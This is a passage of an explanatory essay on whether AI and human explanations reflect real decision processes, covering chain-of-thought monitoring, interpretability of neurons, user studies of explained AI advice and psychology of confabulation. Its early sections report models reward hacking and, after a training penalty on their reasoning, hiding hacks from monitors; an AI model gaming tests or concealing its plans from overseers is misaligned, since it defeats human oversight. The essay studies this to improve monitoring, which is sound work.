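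A model's written reasoning can help people detect misconduct even when it is incomplete, because one sentence can be enough to reveal the plan. *CoT Monitoring*, from OpenAI, describes using another model to read o3-mini's reasoning while o3-mini wrote software. The monitor looked for reward hacking, meaning getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching only o3-mini's actions and outputs, even when the monitor was the weaker model.

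Newer models may need to write out less of their reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI found a "substantial decrease" in how well people could monitor GPT-6 Astra through its reasoning, compared with earlier models. Astra can also complete many more tasks without a chain of thought. Press reports, which OpenAI has not categorically confirmed, say it has a "looped" design that allows more internal reasoning before it has to write. That would weaken the argument from working memory. Google describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors, but says its reasoning is still legible and informative.

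Davies and Bearman want companies to publish regular measurements so that outsiders can track this decline. They also want qualified outsiders to see the raw reasoning and relevant details of each model's design, because a model can produce readable reasoning without needing it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published some, but not all, of the proposed measurements. OpenAI released Astra despite its own findings, so disclosure may not be enough to preserve readable reasoning.

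### Penalising what the model writes

Penalising a model during training for writing that it is about to cheat can teach it to stop mentioning the cheating without teaching it to stop cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for that model, gives an example from a smaller training run that was not part of any production model. Google had accidentally let a penalty for reward hacking apply to the written reasoning.

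According to results quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

Suppose there were 1,000 hacks at the start and their number grew in line with those features, to 1,260. Hacks not mentioned in the model's reasoning would have risen from 112 to about 459, while those mentioned would have fallen from 888 to about 801. Someone who counted only the mentioned hacks might have concluded that the model was improving.

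In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The policy has a drawback for anyone who wants polished explanations, since training a model to write reasoning that readers approve of could make that reasoning more plausible and less faithful.

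### Comparing the account with the computation

To find out whether a model's account is true, researchers can compare it with what happens inside the network. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this for simple addition in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9, and together the pathways produced 95.

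When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The arithmetic was correct, but the model had not used that method. It had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and had separately learned to do addition by whatever means gave the right answer. The hint test could not have found this mismatch, because the explanation described the wrong procedure rather than omitting an outside influence.

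Other experiments suggest that models have some access to their own internal states. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own replies to hypothetical questions. A model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour could predict it. This suggests that the first model was using information not in the examples. The advantage appeared on simple tasks but not on more complex ones.

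Lindsey tested such access more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the pattern of activity that a concept produces in a network, added that pattern while the model was doing something else, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time under the best conditions. It rarely reported a concept when none had been injected.

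In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the network's earlier activity, the model more often accepted the word as intended and invented a reason for it, much as people do when they confabulate. Its account therefore depended partly on its internal state, as a faithful report should, even though the reason was made up.

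These results suggest that a model has some access to its own workings, but they are a weak basis for trusting its explanation of a loan refusal. Detecting one strong, artificial signal a fifth of the time is much easier than working out which of many ordinary inputs determined a decision.

Researchers are trying to detect unfaithful explanations by examining a model's internal values as it generates text. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, translate these values into words, layer by layer, for each token of the reasoning. They train a classifier on the results to detect where the written reasoning departs from the computation. The classifier learns from examples labelled as faithful or unfaithful, so flaws in the test used to label them can lead to errors in the classifier.

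### How much researchers can read

Reading a network directly requires parts that people can understand. The obvious candidates are neurons, the individual units whose values combine to produce the output. But early studies found neurons that seemed to respond to several unrelated things, such as one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers therefore trained a second model to separate the network's activity into "features" with clearer meanings, which brought back Rudin's problem of explaining one model with another.

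In the autumn of 2026, several studies challenged that view of neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata studies the positive and negative values of each neuron separately and calls them "poles". In the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of poles appeared to have one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak responses researchers include.

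Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model became active for both a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel. In both cases it made the word "John" more likely, which connects the seemingly unrelated subjects, since the program is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off, which gives the kind of causal evidence DARPA wants from AI Forge. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons could describe a model's computations about as compactly as learned features.

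Researchers could know what most neurons do and still be unable to explain most of a model's behaviour. No single figure gives the share of behaviour these methods explain, and the closest figures measure different things. Anthropic's researchers said in 2025 that the tracing method used for the addition example gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, it captured only part of what the network did.

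In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested written descriptions of individual neurons in another Qwen model. They removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong responses with ones simulated from the description. This undid 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The result shows that the descriptions capture much of what single neurons do when strongly active, but not that they explain 73 per cent of the model's decisions.

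The same researchers found that switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of responses in the part of the network they studied raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. This seems to leave much less to explain, though the number of neurons needed can still be large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 models and found that larger models needed more neurons, although these made up a smaller share of the total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 per token in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Even if every neuron had a perfectly accurate description, reading one per second without a break would take more than three days for a single token in the largest model.

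An explanation therefore has to summarise the neurons, and a summary can be unfaithful even when every neuron is described correctly. Investigators have less to summarise if they ask a narrow question. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared a model's neurons before and after extra training, and found that the differences helped an auditor discover hidden behaviour in the model. Selected neurons also generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually not as well as classifiers trained for the purpose. A bank might use similar methods to look for signs that its model responds to an applicant's sex, and then check them by changing that detail in the application.

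## Do explanations help people catch the machine's mistakes?

Even a faithful explanation might not help a loan officer tell whether a system's recommendation is a mistake. The officer has the recommendation, perhaps an explanation, and a few minutes to decide, whereas researchers who audit a model can look inside it and run it as often as they like.

### What to compare

As in DARPA's plan, a proper test compares people who receive the system's advice with people who also receive an explanation. It should also measure how well people and the system each do alone. A bank, for example, needs those results to decide whether to combine the two or use whichever is more accurate alone.

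In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed eight earlier studies in which people worked with explained advice from an AI. In all eight, the AI alone did better than people using its advice. In one study, people detected fake hotel reviews with 51 per cent accuracy alone and 75 per cent with explained advice, while the AI alone reached 87 per cent.

When a system is much more accurate than its users, anything that persuades them to accept its advice more often will raise their accuracy. Suppose a system makes 100 loan recommendations, of which 80 are right. Without explanations, an officer accepts 64 of the right ones and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, making 74 correct decisions. With explanations, the officer accepts 76 of the right ones but rejects only 4 of the wrong ones, making 80 correct decisions. The officer's accuracy rises by six points, but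 the officer catches fewer than half as many mistakes. Researchers therefore need to count correct decisions separately for cases where the system is right and cases where it is wrong.

Satisfaction, trust and understanding are no substitute for these counts. DARPA's evaluators measured them separately from performance, which can move in a different direction. In *Loss in Value*, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues asked 69 people to predict the moves of a program that played an enlarged version of noughts and crosses. About half saw a list of the five moves the program had rated highest on its previous turn, and more than a third of those people commented on how useful it was. The list helped while the game continued in the same direction. When a move changed the course of the game, the list was out of date, and people who had seen it wrongly predicted moves that were on it significantly more often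 than people who had not.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier research on designs that force users to think, for example by making them wait before they see an explanation. Users of these designs accepted fewer wrong recommendations, but also fewer right ones. They performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

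### Seeing the whole model

Rudin's remedy for unfaithful explanations is a model simple enough to read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such a model helps people notice its errors, in four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments in New York, most with help from a model that, like the bank's formula, added up weighted inputs. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The model used either two of those facts or all eight, and people using it saw either its predictions alone or its weights as well.

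People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at predicting its output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-input model. On ordinary apartments, following the model more closely would have made their estimates more accurate, because the model's estimates were better than their own.

The researchers tested the hardest cases last. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it much too high because it added 350,000 dollars for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who saw the model's weights had the information needed to spot this, but they corrected the price less than people who did not see them. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the weights also made larger errors than people who saw only the predictions,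 and people with no model made the smallest errors.

The same pattern appeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with prices typical of the whole United States. They suspected that the weights gave people too much to look at. The weights drew attention to the model, and two changes that drew it back to the apartment helped. In a later experiment, the researchers added a note about the apartment's unusual layout, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. People who saw the weights also corrected more of the error when they had to make their own estimate before seeing the model.

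These weights were a completely faithful explanation, so unfaithfulness cannot account for the result. Interpretable models may still be useful, because a regulator with time to study the formula could have found the problem with bathrooms before anyone used the model.

### More persuasive, right or wrong

Bansal and colleagues designed their experiment so that people and the AI were about equally accurate, which gave each a chance to correct the other. They recruited 1,626 people online either to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or to answer logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Participants earned more money for correct answers, and on the reviews they could not earn the largest bonuses by copying the AI.

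On beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence level were right 89 per cent of the time. Another group also saw the words LIME ranked as most important, and scored 88 per cent. Explanations, even those written by a person, did not significantly improve accuracy on book reviews or LSAT questions either.

The averages combined two opposite effects. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when that answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on book reviews, people did about 5 per cent better on the AI's mistakes when they saw an explanation. Most of those mistakes were on reviews that people found easy. Participants learned the correct answer after each review, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI fail on easy reviews made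 them more careful.

The researchers also tried highlighting evidence against the AI's answer whenever the AI had low confidence in it. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but when they doubted its answer they still had to find the right one, and their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

Professionals can also miss the machine's mistakes. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read accounts of real patients with respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They judged two cases without AI and six with it, and in three of those six the researchers had deliberately substituted a biased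 model. About half of the participants also saw saliency maps, which were heat maps laid over the X-rays.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. The table shows how far their accuracy rose or fell from there, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased models, but this could have been chance, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The heat maps may have helped a little, but they clearly did not recover the full loss.

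The errors were blatant. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that rated pneumonia as likely whenever a patient was 80 or older. Its heat map highlighted the bones, whose density is a sign of age, instead of the lungs. To benefit from the heat map, a clinician had to notice the bones, realise that the model was using them instead of evidence of disease, and discard its prediction. The clinician then still had to diagnose the patient.

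The heat maps may add little even when the AI is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Working alone, they were right 82.5 per cent of the time, and with the AI's prediction they were right 87.7 per cent of the time. Adding a SmoothGrad heat map brought this to 88.5 per cent, which was not a significant improvement.

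### What it costs to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people who accept wrong advice are often making a reasonable choice about effort. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, there is little reason to check it. For instance, verifying the highlighted words in a beer review requires reading the review.

Five studies with 731 people tested whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested one, usually with 80 per cent accuracy. Some participants also saw a highlighted path to the suggested exit, which went through a wall if the exit was wrong. On mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the path made no reliable difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. On mazes of 50 by 50, which took a lot of work to solve alone, people who saw the path accepted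 fewer wrong exits and were more accurate overall.

The format mattered too. When the researchers gave the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong exits as often as people given no explanation. When they coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit.

This argument can take the form of a simple rule, with an added factor for whether the check would work. Checking is worthwhile when:

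chance that the AI is wrong × chance that checking reveals the error × value of correcting it > effort of checking

Suppose the AI is wrong on one maze in five and checking always reveals the error. If each correct maze earns 50 cents, checking is worth up to 10 cents of effort. If it earns one cent, checking is worth up to a fifth of a cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues compared these two bonuses and found that people accepted fewer wrong exits when the bonus was larger. An explanation can help by reducing the effort of checking or by making errors easier to see. Checking the explanation must also take less effort than redoing the task, because otherwise a careful person would ignore the explanation and do the task themselves.

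The rule also explains the other experiments. In the study of apartment prices, participants received a flat fee of $2.50, and the weights gave them more to read without drawing attention to the unusual number of bathrooms. The clinicians in Jabbour's study had good reason to care about the answer in real life, but the heat map did not show them whether the patient had pneumonia. On the book reviews, the errors were so obvious that people could recognise them with little effort.

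A highlighted path in a maze, however, is an unusually good explanation because anyone can check it. If the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the exit must be right. The path can therefore help people catch mistakes even if it isn't faithful to how the AI found the answer. Few explanations of medical or lending decisions can prove an answer correct in this way. The blue path had a further advantage that would rarely exist in practice, because software that can detect when a path crosses a wall could simply reject the answer.

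### An average over 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by roughly 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large effect, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by roughly 0.23.

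Neither explanations nor information about the AI's confidence made a significant difference to these results. The results did depend on whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination beat both by 0.46 on average when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same study. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time on both. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was less than the AI scored alone. On photographs of birds, they scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with it. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This fits the rule about checking, because somebody who knows birds can recognise a wrong label at a glance.

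The finding on explanations is weaker evidence than it may seem. The experiments' results varied enormously, and Vaccaro and colleagues say they had too few studies to detect whether a factor such as explanation helps only in combination with others. If some explanations make checking easy and others only persuade, the average effect across both kinds could easily be near zero. The result is still evidence against the idea that adding any explanation to a decision support system generally makes its users more accurate.

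### When a language model writes the explanation

Readers have to work out for themselves what a heat map means. A language model can write an argument in plain sentences, which is easier to follow but may also be more convincing when the answer is wrong.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied how people judge a model's answers when they cannot check them themselves. They gave high school graduates hard questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but generally not enough to solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 participants, and each group saw different material along with the answers. The column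 for wrong answers can be calculated from the other two, because half of the answers were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Correct judgements (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61 | 53 | 54 |
| Chain of thought | 76 | 55 | 60 |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 65 | 52 | 56 |
| Argument for the answer | 75 | 58 | 58 |
| Arguments for and against | 68 | 47 | 60 |

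Palod and colleagues conclude that the chain of thought and the one-sided argument persuaded people without informing them, and that only the two-sided arguments helped them tell right answers from wrong. The figures do not fully support this. The chain of thought raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only 2, and the gap between the two was as large as with the two-sided arguments. People accepted fewer wrong answers with the two-sided arguments, which matters most when a missed error would do serious harm. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference between 55 and 47 per cent could easily be due to chance.

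It is clearer that none of this material made people good at catching errors. Even when they saw arguments on both sides, participants accepted nearly half of the wrong answers. They also rated the chain of thought and its summary as the least helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer, although these are the explanations people most often take for a record of its reasoning.

In other recent experiments, explanations did more to persuade people than to help them spot errors. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people relied on the AI more when it gave explanations, but much of the increase came from cases where its prediction was wrong, and their overall accuracy did not meaningfully change. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants received a crucial fact and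 were told that the AI did not have it. Agreement with the AI was still 77.3 per cent among those who saw none of its reasoning, compared with 81.3 per cent among those who saw brief reasoning and 81.7 per cent among those who saw extensive reasoning. The effect is small, but seeing the reasoning made people less likely to overrule the AI even though they had a specific reason to do so.

Some readers do not examine the model's reasoning at all. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), researchers planted errors in a model's written reasoning. Participants' trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion, and those who agreed noticed fewer of the errors.

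*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging result, but only on one of its two tasks. The first task used visual puzzles in which people had to work out the missing panel in a pattern. In one study, 27 people answered each puzzle alone (37.0 per cent correct), again after seeing the AI's answer (49.8 per cent), and once more after seeing an explanation (48.8 per cent). Their confidence rose only after the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy. In a second study, separate groups of 20 saw different kinds of support. When the AI was wrong, people who read a language model's explanation found the right solution to only 16 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 37.5 per cent for people who instead saw how probable the AI rated each option. The difference fell just short of statistical significance.

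Cohen and colleagues then gave 80 people LSAT questions, with an AI that was right 60 per cent of the time. The percentages below show how often people chose the correct answer.

| Shown to participants | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5 | 27.5 | 48.5 |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0 | 35.0 | 47.0 |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3 | 36.2 | 55.5 |
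| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2 | 47.5 | 72.5 |

The language model's explanations improved results in both columns, which persuasion alone could not have done. People who read them were also more accurate than the AI, but they left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected. Each group had only 20 people.

The two tasks may have given such different results because the LSAT explanations were easier to check. An LSAT question is a short passage of argument, so a reader can compare the explanation with it line by line and see where a step doesn't follow. With the puzzles, the reader has to match a verbal description of a visual pattern to the picture, much like the written directions through the maze. But the puzzle explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the LSAT explanations from ChatGPT-5, so the difference could also be due to the models.

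Two further results suggest that people benefit when an explanation gives them something to test. Palod and colleagues describe a study by Kim and others in which language-model explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, people without medical training interpreted radiology reports. In some cases where both the reader and the AI had been wrong, seeing the explanation for the AI's mistake led readers to the correct answer. The researchers think the explanation prompted readers to reconsider their own judgement.

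### How many methods anyone has tested on people

Most research on explainable AI appears not to test its methods on people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on the subject in a large database and searched their titles and abstracts for phrases such as "human evaluation" and "user feedback", which left 253. They read these, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had tested their methods on people. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the researchers work, gives the number as 126 in its account of the study. Either number is about 0.7 per cent of 18,254.

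That percentage counts the other 18,001 papers as having no test on people, although Suh and colleagues did not read them. Their search terms also left out "user study", a common name for such tests, so they probably missed some. Of the on-topic papers they did read, 54 per cent had tested their methods on people, but that figure is too high for the whole field because they had searched for papers that mentioned human testing. Suh and colleagues point out that even if the true number were ten times their count, the share would be only 7 per cent.

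Smaller reviews give higher figures. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) reports that 33 per cent of the papers it covers relied on anecdotal evidence alone, such as a few convincing-looking examples, while 58 per cent used some quantitative measure. Many of these measures involve no people. According to Suh and colleagues, only about one in five papers in that review tested a method on users. The review drew on leading AI conferences, where standards may be higher than in the field as a whole.

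A paper could also count as tested with very little evidence. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Many recruited students to judge systems meant for doctors or pilots. Some used only a yes-or-no question about whether participants thought the system was explainable, which cannot show whether anyone would have caught a mistake.

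## How well can people explain their own decisions?

A loan officer who overrules the bank's system can nearly always explain why when a colleague asks. Psychologists have spent half a century testing whether such explanations are true. They cannot directly observe a decision being made in someone's head, so they change something that affects the decision and see whether people's explanations reflect the change. Researchers use the same approach when they plant hints in a language model's questions.

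### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which researchers asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it might have affected the choice, almost everyone denied it.

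In another study, they had 81 students memorise pairs of words chosen to influence their later answers. The pair "ocean" and "moon", for example, was meant to make students say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the intended answers from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned one as a reason for their answer. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

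People also reported influences that had no effect. Students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Those who read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib found the extract just as moving. Yet 86 per cent of those who had read the passage said it had increased the emotional impact.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain a decision by judging which causes seem plausible, not by remembering how they made it. People base these judgements on theories about behaviour that they share with others in their culture. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people may only be applying a general belief about why people enjoy parties.

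If that is right, a stranger who knows the same theories should be able to explain a decision as well as the person who made it. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a file about a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied five facts, including whether she was attractive, whether she had excellent academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants judged her on four qualities and then estimated how each fact had affected each judgement. Observers who had not read the file guessed how such facts would affect people's judgements. The table shows how closely the participants' estimates correlated with the real effects and with the observers' guesses.

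| Judgement | Correlation with real effects | Correlation with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants knew what had influenced their judgements of intelligence, but the observers guessed those influences just as accurately. On the other three judgements, both groups were wrong in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson therefore argue that a correct explanation is evidence of introspection (direct awareness of one's own mental processes) only if it is more accurate than an informed outsider's guess.

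The correlations are less decisive than they look because they compare group averages, which reveal little about what any one person knew, and each is based on only five facts. Critics who reanalysed the experiment objected to its statistical tests and found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own mental processes.

### Causes and reasons

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several weaknesses. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and the planted influence might have contributed to a choice without being its main cause. In the detergent study, roughly half of those who gave an intended answer would have given it anyway, so some of the students who credited their mother may have been right. Shoppers may also have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues more broadly that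 the results do not hold up once one allows for participants responding to what they think the researcher expects.

In a 2014 review, the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks argued that many studies of unconscious influence test awareness badly, for example by asking about the wrong thing. Suppose a shopper in Nisbett and Wilson's study looks at the stockings from left to right and prefers each new pair unless it seems worse than the previous one. The shopper will end up with the right-most pair because it came last. Position affected the choice only by setting the order, so a shopper who denies choosing by position is describing the decision correctly. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves suggested that shoppers might hold off choosing the first garments they saw.

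*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) generalises the point. It argues that sceptics confuse the psychological causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection.

A cause is anything that made a difference to a decision, while a reason is something the person counted for or against an option. A loan officer might refuse an applicant because of three late payments, but might have been more lenient after a better night's sleep. An officer who cites only the late payments gives a true reason but leaves out a cause, the poor sleep. The stocking study mainly shows that people miss causes. It does not establish that they are wrong about their reasons, although any shopper who praised the finer weave of one pair was wrong about the stockings, which were identical.

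The timing of the question matters too. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who defended the use of verbal reports in psychology, argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to at the time. For example, someone doing long multiplication aloud can report each intermediate result. When people explain a decision afterwards, they may have forgotten such steps and have to infer them. Other steps never enter awareness. Nisbett and Wilson give the example of recalling your mother's maiden name. If someone asks how you recalled it, you can only say that it came to you.

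### When the speaker cannot know

Some of the most dramatic evidence that people invent reasons comes from split-brain patients. Surgeons treated these patients' severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. The left half usually controls speech and the right hand, while the right half controls the left hand. Researchers can send a picture to only one half by showing it on one side of the patient's field of view.

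*Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes the best-known experiment. Researchers showed a chicken claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which produced this answer, had no information about the snow.

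The same patient could read with his right hemisphere, so researchers also showed that hemisphere the command "stand up". *A little history goes a long way* recounts that he stood and, when they asked him why, said he had needed to stretch. Michael Gazzaniga, one of the researchers who studied him, attributes such answers to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere that continually makes sense of what the person does.

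These are clear cases of confabulation, because the researchers knew the real cause and knew that the speaking hemisphere had no access to it. But the patient was unusual. *A divided mind* (LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga, 1977) describes him as the first split-brain patient with extensive language skills in both hemispheres. *Reason and less* also warns that ordinary errors of self-explanation may differ from split-brain confabulation more than they resemble it. In its example, an employer chooses the more attractive of two similar candidates and cites qualifications. The employer may have considered the qualifications, whereas the chicken shed played no part in the patient's choice of the shovel.

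### Explaining a choice you did not make

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports a Swedish experiment that produced similar answers in people with intact brains. The researchers showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. Each person saw 15 pairs. For three of them, the experimenter used a conjuring trick with hidden cards to hand over the photograph the person had rejected. The participant immediately had to explain the choice.

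Participants noticed the switch at the time in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13 per cent. Counting the switches they reported noticing later raised the figure to no more than 26 per cent. They noticed somewhat more switches when they could look at the faces for as long as they liked, but no more when the two faces were very different. The researchers named the effect "choice blindness". Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that follow-up interviews had ruled out the possibility that people had noticed but were afraid to say so.

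Independent raters found the explanations for switched faces as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Some explanations cited features that only the wrong face had, so they could not have described why the person made the original choice. Others fitted only the original face, as when a participant praised a woman's smile while holding a photograph of a different woman, who looked solemn. In those cases, the participant was still giving part of the real reason. Other explanations were general enough to apply to either woman.

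The photograph experiment is stronger evidence against self-explanation than the stocking study, because some participants gave reasons that cannot have been their reasons. Peters notes that philosophers have used it to argue that human decisions are as opaque as those of neural networks. But the experiment shows how people respond when someone has misled them about what they chose. They may have assumed that they were holding the right photograph and described what was attractive about it. When nobody switches the photographs, the same habit could produce an explanation that is true, false or partly true. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that confabulation is the norm, but they do not claim to have shown it, and they do not doubt that people can form specific and detailed intentions.

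Choice blindness also occurs with more familiar choices. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, asked shoppers to choose between two jams or two teas. They then secretly switched the contents of the containers and asked the shoppers to sample their choice again and explain it. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. They missed at least half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

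People also make the opposite mistake. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people rejected, with very high confidence, the outcome they had wanted when they reached it through an incorrect action. This suggests that people sometimes judge whether they got what they chose by what they did rather than by what they received.

### Moral judgements

Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) tried a similar trick with moral opinions, which matter more than preferences for jam. People filled in a survey on a clipboard, rating how far they agreed with statements about moral principles or current issues. A hidden patch of glue then removed two of the statements and exposed versions with the opposite meaning, so the original ratings now expressed the opposite view. When the researchers asked participants to explain their answers, 69 per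 cent accepted at least one of the two reversed statements, and many argued, often coherently, against the position they had just taken.

Jonathan Haidt and colleagues described a different failure, which they called moral dumbfounding. In interviews around 2000, they told students about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who sleep together once. In the story, the siblings use two forms of contraception, enjoy the experience, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students said it was wrong. When they mentioned birth defects or emotional harm, the interviewer pointed out that the story excluded these. Many eventually admitted that they could not explain their judgement, but they did not change it. Haidt took this as evidence that people often reach moral judgements by intuition and look for reasons afterwards.

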